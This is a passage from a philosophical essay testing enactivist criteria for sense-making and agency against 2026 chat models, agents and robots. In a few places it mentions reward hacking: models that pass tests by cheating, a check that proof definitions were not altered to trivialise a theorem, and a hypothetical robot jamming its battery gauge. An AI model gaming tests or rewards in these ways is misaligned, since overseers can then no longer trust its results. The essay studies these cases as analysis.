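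That leaves Froese's proposal to treat language models as a new kind of sense-maker. Mathematics at least has a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each proof. But nothing was at stake for Claude when a lemma failed, so by the usual enactive definition Claude wasn't sense-making.

Haugeland's requirement suggests a kind of stake other than survival. A mathematician who finds a hole in her proof is bothered because the proof is wrong, whether or not the hole threatens her health or salary. If a system insisted on getting things right in this way, Froese could say that truth was at stake for it even though survival wasn't. An AI agent that discards a faulty lemma shows some of this insistence in its behavior.

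The people who checked the Riemann proof seem not to have relied on Claude to care about getting it right. One check that Torres describes confirmed that no key definition had changed in a way that made the theorem trivially true. Rubinstein searched the files for anything that could bring in an unproved assumption. Referees look for mistakes in human proofs too, but they seldom have to ask whether the author has redefined the problem in order to solve it. The precaution made sense because models that engineers reward for passing tests have sometimes passed them by cheating. A system that cheats is directed at the test rather than the problem, much as Smith's reckoning system works with its map rather than the world. The checks found no such trick, but this doesn't show that Claude cared, since an indifferent system can also produce an honest proof.

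Froese would face a problem even with a system that never cheated. Enactivists argue that things come to matter because living things have something to lose. If truth can matter to a system that has nothing to lose, Froese needs another explanation, one that applies to a theorem prover but not to a thermostat or a pocket calculator.

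## Turning the accounts into criteria and machines

To explain why truth could matter to a theorem prover but not to a pocket calculator, Froese would have to specify what the prover has that the calculator lacks. The other accounts need equally specific criteria. The table states each account's criteria as precisely as its defenders' work allows and applies them to the chat models, AI agents and robots with learned controllers of late 2026.

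| Criterion | What it requires | What someone could observe | Who shows it in 2026 | What stays disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | Processes that sustain one another, would run down alone, and steer away from breakdown | Whether stopping one process makes the others fail; whether the system acts before it is in danger | None of the three; some robots recharge, but they don't rebuild themselves | Whether survival is good for a system or just keeps it going |
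| Agency | An individual that regulates its interactions by its own norms | Whether it changes the terms of an interaction because of its own state | Chat model: barely. Agent and robot: they regulate, but by norms others set | Where the system ends; what makes a norm its own |
| Sensorimotor mastery | Skill in how sensations change with movement | Whether it recovers when someone rearranges its sensors | Chat model: no. Agent: only if software tools count as a body. Robot: partly | What counts as a body |
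| Sensory grounding | Words connected to things through the senses | Whether it picks out the right things when it hears or reads their names | Chat model and agent: partly, through images. Robot: more directly | Whether other people's words can make the connection |
| Participation | Adjusting to a partner, with something to lose | Whether it repairs misunderstandings; whether conversations have lasting effects on it | Chat model: repairs only. Agent: repairs and some lasting effects, through notes. Robot: depends on its language model | Whether a speaker needs something to lose |
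| Caring about truth | Insisting on getting things right | Whether it reports its own errors when hiding them would pay | Chat model and agent: sometimes, though some have cheated. Robot: unclear | Whether behavior can show caring |

### Which criteria people can test

Sensorimotor mastery is the easiest to turn into an experiment. People who wear goggles that distort their view eventually adapt, and in 2000 Di Paolo gave simulated robots a similar problem. As Froese and Ziemke describe it, he used simulated evolution to produce robots that steered toward lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within set limits. He then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robots turned away from the lights, which pushed their neurons outside the limits and triggered changes in the connections between them. Some robots kept changing until they could approach lights again, although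 they had never evolved with swapped sensors.

Anyone could run a test like this on a physical robot without a theory of what a body is. To run it on an AI agent, the tester would first have to decide whether a programming console counts as sensors and limbs. If it does, the tester could secretly swap two commands and see whether the agent notices and adjusts. A good agent might well do so, but someone who thinks a body has to be made of matter wouldn't accept that as a pass.

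Sensory grounding is also partly testable, for example by asking a robot for the lemon and seeing what it brings. This would show whether the robot can connect the word "lemon" to lemons, but not whether a model trained only on text is connected to lemons through the people who wrote about them.

Self-maintenance requires that a system's processes depend on one another and that failing to maintain itself be bad for the system. People can test only the first part. A chat model fails that test because its weights don't decay when its conversations stop. Even if a system passed, that wouldn't show that failure would be bad for it, and *Living systems* denies that enactivists can draw this conclusion even about organisms. Anyone who draws it must already accept that a condition for continuing to exist can also be a norm.

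Whether a system can participate depends on the same decision if each partner must be autonomous, although observers can easily count how often it asks what someone meant. To test whether a system cares about truth, a tester could give it a task in which reporting its own mistake would lower its score and nobody else would find the mistake. A system that consistently reported such mistakes would show the insistence Haugeland described. A critic could object that the system wasn't bothered by its mistakes, but we usually rely on behavior to judge whether other people are bothered, too.

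### Whether agency depends on the observer

Some AI researchers think that every condition for agency depends on a prior decision. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, but treat adaptivity as a separate fourth condition. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of the four:

- To identify the individual, the observer has to draw a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what she is doing with it.
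- To find the source of an action, the observer has to choose which variables to include in a causal model. One reasonable choice may reveal an agent where another doesn't.
- To identify a goal, the observer has to rule out trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves as if 20 degrees were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill.
- To identify adaptation, the observer has to decide which changes count. A driver who always stops at red lights and goes at green ones changes her behavior with the light, but never changes her rule.

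Their point about goals has a mathematical basis. Researchers sometimes try to infer a system's reward from its behavior. But a reward of zero for every action fits any behavior, because it makes all actions equally good. Behavior alone therefore can't establish what a system is trying to achieve, and researchers need a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations.

Abel and his co-authors are right that these choices are necessary, but they also call them arbitrary, which doesn't follow. A physicist has to choose a frame of reference to say how fast two cars are moving, but whether they collide doesn't depend on the frame. Similarly, a bacterium's membrane breaks down when its metabolism stops, whether or not an observer counts the surrounding water as part of the bacterium. Some facts about self-maintenance may therefore depend less on the choice of frame than facts about goals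 do. Abel and his co-authors leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible standard.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes the opposite approach and looks for agency in the system itself. It argues that a theory of agency has to explain how an action starts, and that calling something an agent because the description is useful doesn't explain this.

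Researchers who agree to measure agency may still measure different things. *Active Inference* (2026), which considers how to assess agency in AI systems, requires that a system's beliefs and desires explain its actions and that the actions follow rationally from them. It links adaptivity to learning and updating a model of the world, whereas Di Paolo used the word for a system's ability to turn away from its own breakdown. An AI agent could do well by the first standard of adaptivity and fail the second, so a report that it "shows adaptivity" would mean little without the definition.

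### Two design principles from 2009

Froese and Ziemke turned the enactive account into design principles for engineers. The first is that a system must generate its own identity, at some level of description. The second is that it must actively regulate how it senses and acts in relation to some limit on its viability. If a designer sets that limit, the system meets only a weak version of the second principle, as Di Paolo's light-seeking robots did.

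They call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI, because it seems to rule out the usual ways of making a robot. An engineer who designs a robot determines what the robot is. Simulated evolution doesn't avoid this, because someone has to specify the individuals that the program selects among. Engineers would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, and hope that it does something useful.

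One of Froese and Ziemke's examples is a simulated cell by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki. Particles inside the cell formed pieces of its boundary, and when the boundary sometimes broke, new pieces repaired it. When there was more food on one side, the boundary broke and healed more often on the other side, and the cell drifted toward the food. Nobody had programmed it to seek food. The cell met the first principle, at least as a model, but not the second, because it couldn't regulate its drifting. Froese and Ziemke suggested letting the cell control how often pieces left its boundary, which affected its shape and speed.

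The principles are definite enough to classify most machines, but EcoBot-II is a difficult case. The robot got its electricity from microbes that digested raw organic matter in onboard fuel cells. Because the microbes could die, its power supply was more fragile than mains electricity. Froese and Ziemke still concluded that the robot didn't produce itself, and they agreed with its makers that the system was a partnership between a robot and microbes.

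They then considered a future version that gathered its own food, so that its foraging would feed the microbes and the microbes would power its foraging. They suggested that this cycle of foraging and digestion might be autonomous even though the robot wasn't. They admitted that nobody knew how to identify an autonomous system in a pattern of behavior rather than in a set of chemicals. This weakens the first principle as a test, because a machine that fails under one description might pass under another that nobody has thought of.

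### A network that regulates its own learning

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio similarly argued that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They proposed machines with the goal of preserving themselves, based on homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep conditions such as temperature within livable limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they hoped such machines would develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling".

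In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a small neural network on this idea. They objected that earlier "homeostatic" programs only kept an arbitrary number within a range, and that failing to do so didn't affect how the program itself worked. They wanted a network whose ability to think depended on what it thought about. They compared it to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also drink one or the other to stay alert.

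The network learned to recognize handwritten digits and put its own learning rate at risk. This rate determines how much a network changes after each error. If it is too low, the network adapts slowly, and if it is too high, the network overcorrects. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the rate, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. For example, if the rate was 0.005 and the current digit was a 7, ingesting it would raise the rate to 0.0055. The network compared how well it would classify recent images at each rate and chose the better one.

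The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every 0 counted as a 9 and every 9 as a 0. They ran each condition 20 times and compared the self-regulating network with one that had a constant learning rate and one whose rate changed at random. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate, and the self-regulating network was only slightly worse with up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. With 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

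This is a useful result about learning in a changing world, but it is weaker evidence about need. A higher constant learning rate might also have worked better when swaps were frequent. The researchers didn't compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate during training, and they used only two fairly simple sets of images.

Their pseudocode, the published outline of the program, has a more basic problem. The change in the learning rate depends on which digit the network predicts. If it classifies a 3 as an 8, the learning rate can still increase as it would for an 8. But someone who mistakes beer for coffee still gets drunk. The outlined program therefore doesn't expose the network to the real effects of things it has misidentified, which was the point of the comparison. The program tries a slightly higher or lower rate and keeps it if recent accuracy improves.

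The network goes further than a program with a number labeled "hunger", because its learning rate affects how well it learns. But the researchers decided which digits would change the rate and wrote the rule for choosing between rates. A network that selected poor rates would become inaccurate but would continue to exist.

### Giving language models needs

Kadambi and colleagues propose adding internal states, such as energy, heat stress and arousal, to models that process both images and text. These states would change over time and affect what counted as rewarding for the model. They wrote that, as of 2025, nobody had given such a model internal states in the biological sense.

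Kadambi and her co-authors also propose tests. In one, a model would have to keep its energy and temperature stable by resting or finding food, even when this interfered with a task. In another, one system's condition would affect another's, and researchers would see whether the systems helped each other. They cite work in which artificial agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked.

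A chat model could pass the first test too easily. If the software reported the model's energy as 12 percent, the model could choose to rest because its training text describes what tired people do. A stricter test would reduce the model's available computation as its energy fell, without giving it the reason. Neglecting its energy would then make it worse at everything, as lack of sleep does to a person. An engineer would still have created the link between energy and performance, but the model would have to learn about it from its effects.

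### What reinforcement learning and robots add

Rafiee and Sutton think reinforcement learning, a field Sutton helped found, already has part of what enactivists want. They distinguish whether a system can evaluate what it is doing from whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself. Talk of a system's "own" standards can blur these two questions.

Rafiee and Sutton argue that a system that only learns to match labels doesn't evaluate its own situation, because someone else marks each answer right or wrong. A thermostat does so in a limited way, by continually measuring how far the room's temperature is from a target. A reinforcement learner can judge a series of actions by their later results. It also gathers its own data by acting, which brings it closer to the enactive view of experience, but its designers usually define the reward. Some researchers reward a system for improving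 its predictions or learning new skills, so that it explores without being told what to find. Rafiee and Sutton see this as progress, but say that no system yet has standards that arise from its own organization.

They acknowledge that they haven't made the enactive concepts testable and ask, for example, what benchmark could distinguish skillful engagement with the world from reproducing patterns. Di Paolo's swapped sensors would be a reasonable start, as long as the system hadn't trained on that change.

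Robots with learned controllers are the obvious candidates for such a test. Google DeepMind's 2025 Gemini Robotics combines a model that understands images and language with one that produces movements. Kadambi and colleagues report that a version designed to reason about physical space completed about twice as many tasks as the ordinary Gemini 2.0 model, without further training on those tasks. The software can also control different bodies, including a pair of robotic arms and a humanoid.

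That flexibility bears on Rafiee and Sutton's claim that sensorimotor skill depends on the particular body that has it. If a model can move from one body to another, some of its skill may not be tied to either. But the model may also have learned separate skills for each body, and only tests with an unfamiliar body could show how much skill carries over. People adapt to a mechanical grabber within minutes, so a skill can depend on a body without being limited to one fixed shape.

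Robots with such controllers partly meet the sensorimotor criterion, because they use camera images to correct their movements, but how well they do this is less certain. In 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros thought it was too early to judge whether such robots would succeed. The evaluations that Kadambi and colleagues describe also concern planning and spatial reasoning, so a better score wouldn't show that anything was good or bad for the robot.

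### A robot rewarded for its battery level

The difference between measuring a need and having one is easiest to see in a robot whose only reward is its battery level. Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), define basic rewards as outcomes that meet a body's needs. A simple version for the robot starts with its shortfall, D, which is how far its charge, b, is below 100 percent. Its reward, r, is the amount by which an action reduces the shortfall:

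D = 100 − b

r = D(before) − D(after)

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several ways of defining such rewards and found that the change in shortfall worked best.

Suppose the robot has 40 percent charge and the nearest charger is two moves away. Each move uses 5 percent, and the charger then takes the battery from 30 to 90 percent. The rewards are −5, −5 and 60. Reinforcement learners usually count later rewards for a little less, so if each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the trip is worth:

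−5 + 0.9 × (−5) + 0.81 × 60 = 39.1

The total is positive, so the robot can learn to make the trip even though the first two moves leave it worse off. A controller that evaluated only its next move would stay where it was.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) says that this kind of learning bases value on internal conditions for viability, unlike curiosity, which rewards a system for finding something new. But measuring charge inside the robot's casing doesn't make a full battery the robot's goal, just as having a fuel gauge inside a car doesn't make a full tank the car's goal.

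Reversing the reward would help show whether the norm is the robot's or its designer's. If the designer swapped "before" and "after" in the formula, the robot would learn to drain its battery as skillfully as it had charged it, because nothing else in the robot would favor charging. A mutation might likewise make a bacterium swim away from food, but the bacterium would die, whereas the robot, like the robot vacuum cleaner, would only need recharging.

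The robot might also learn to jam its battery gauge at 100 percent. It would collect the reward for a full charge and lose none of it as it moved, even while the battery ran down. People can fool their gauges too, for example by taking a painkiller and continuing to run on a broken foot, but the foot gets worse whether or not it hurts. Jamming the gauge, by contrast, is a success by the only standard the designer gave the robot.

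The robot does have one need that its designer didn't make up, since it can't move without charge, whatever the reward. Finding chargers keeps it moving, and moving lets it find chargers, so its activity partly sustains itself, as in Froese and Ziemke's foraging robot. But the goal of staying charged comes from its designer. If the activity counted as a system in its own right, an empty battery might be bad for that system, though not for the robot's metal and plastic.

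A simulated metabolism would change part of this, because the standard for what is good would belong more to the system than a written reward does. Suppose the designer removes the reward and installs a simulated cell like Ikegami and Suzuki's. The battery supplies the cell's raw material, and the cell's drifting steers the robot. If this arrangement led the robot to chargers, no line of the program would define charge as good. Nor could the designer reverse the goal by changing one formula, because the robot's behavior would come from how the cell's parts maintained one another.

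But the designer would still have set the simulated membrane's decay rate and connected the battery to the cell, and anyone could restart a dead cell from a saved copy. Di Paolo and Thompson would still call this setup a model of an autonomous system, not a real one, although Froese and Ziemke report that enactivists disagree about whether a simulation can be genuinely autonomous.

The simulated cell separates two objections to the battery robot. Someone who objects only that a designer wrote down the robot's goal should be more willing to accept the version with the cell. Someone who objects that the robot doesn't make itself should reject both versions and wait for a robot whose physical parts depend on what it does.

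### Whether the criteria keep moving

People often complain that critics of AI ask for something new whenever a machine does what they asked for before. This complaint is largely fair for tests of performance. Barandiaran and Almendros list WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense that researchers made especially hard for language models and that models then passed. Replacing a test is sometimes fair, since a student may pass an exam by memorizing last year's answers. But someone who says each test would settle the matter, and then rejects the result each time, was never really relying on the tests.

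Enactivists can reply that they didn't devise their main conditions to exclude large language models, since they published them long before such models existed. Maturana and Varela described self-production in the 1970s, Di Paolo added adaptivity in 2005, and the design principles and the three conditions for agency date from 2009. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, appeared in 2017.

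Enactivists, however, later adopted a standard that ruled out robots that had met an earlier one. In 1991, *The Embodied Mind*, by Varela, Thompson and Rosch, described the roboticist Rodney Brooks's work as a "fully enactive approach to AI". His robots got around by responding directly to their surroundings, without a detailed inner map. In 2009, Froese and Ziemke wrote that many researchers would no longer call this work fully enactive, because the robots lacked autonomy and adaptivity.

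Enactivists had reasons for requiring self-production and adaptivity other than keeping machines out. The idea of self-production predated *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which mostly left it out, and Di Paolo added adaptivity to solve a problem about living cells. But disappointment with robots also played a part. Brooks had observed that robots were much less robust and flexible than animals, and wondered whether researchers had missed some general truth about living things. Froese and Ziemke offered the enactive principles partly as an answer.

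They also expected the principles to improve performance. They thought that a system that generated its own identity would act flexibly within a situation, and that one that was also adaptive could cope with new situations. Language models now change topic, tone and task in conversation without meeting either principle. The principles are unchanged, but one reason for thinking that machines need them is now weaker. An enactivist who now says that the principles were only about meaning, not performance, would be revising the 2009 case for them.

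Enactivists could protect themselves from the charge by saying now which machine would satisfy them. Thompson's position suggests a robot that continually rebuilds its own parts, acts before it is in danger and falls apart permanently if it fails. If engineers built such a robot, enactivists who then asked for something more would need a reason they could have given before it was built.
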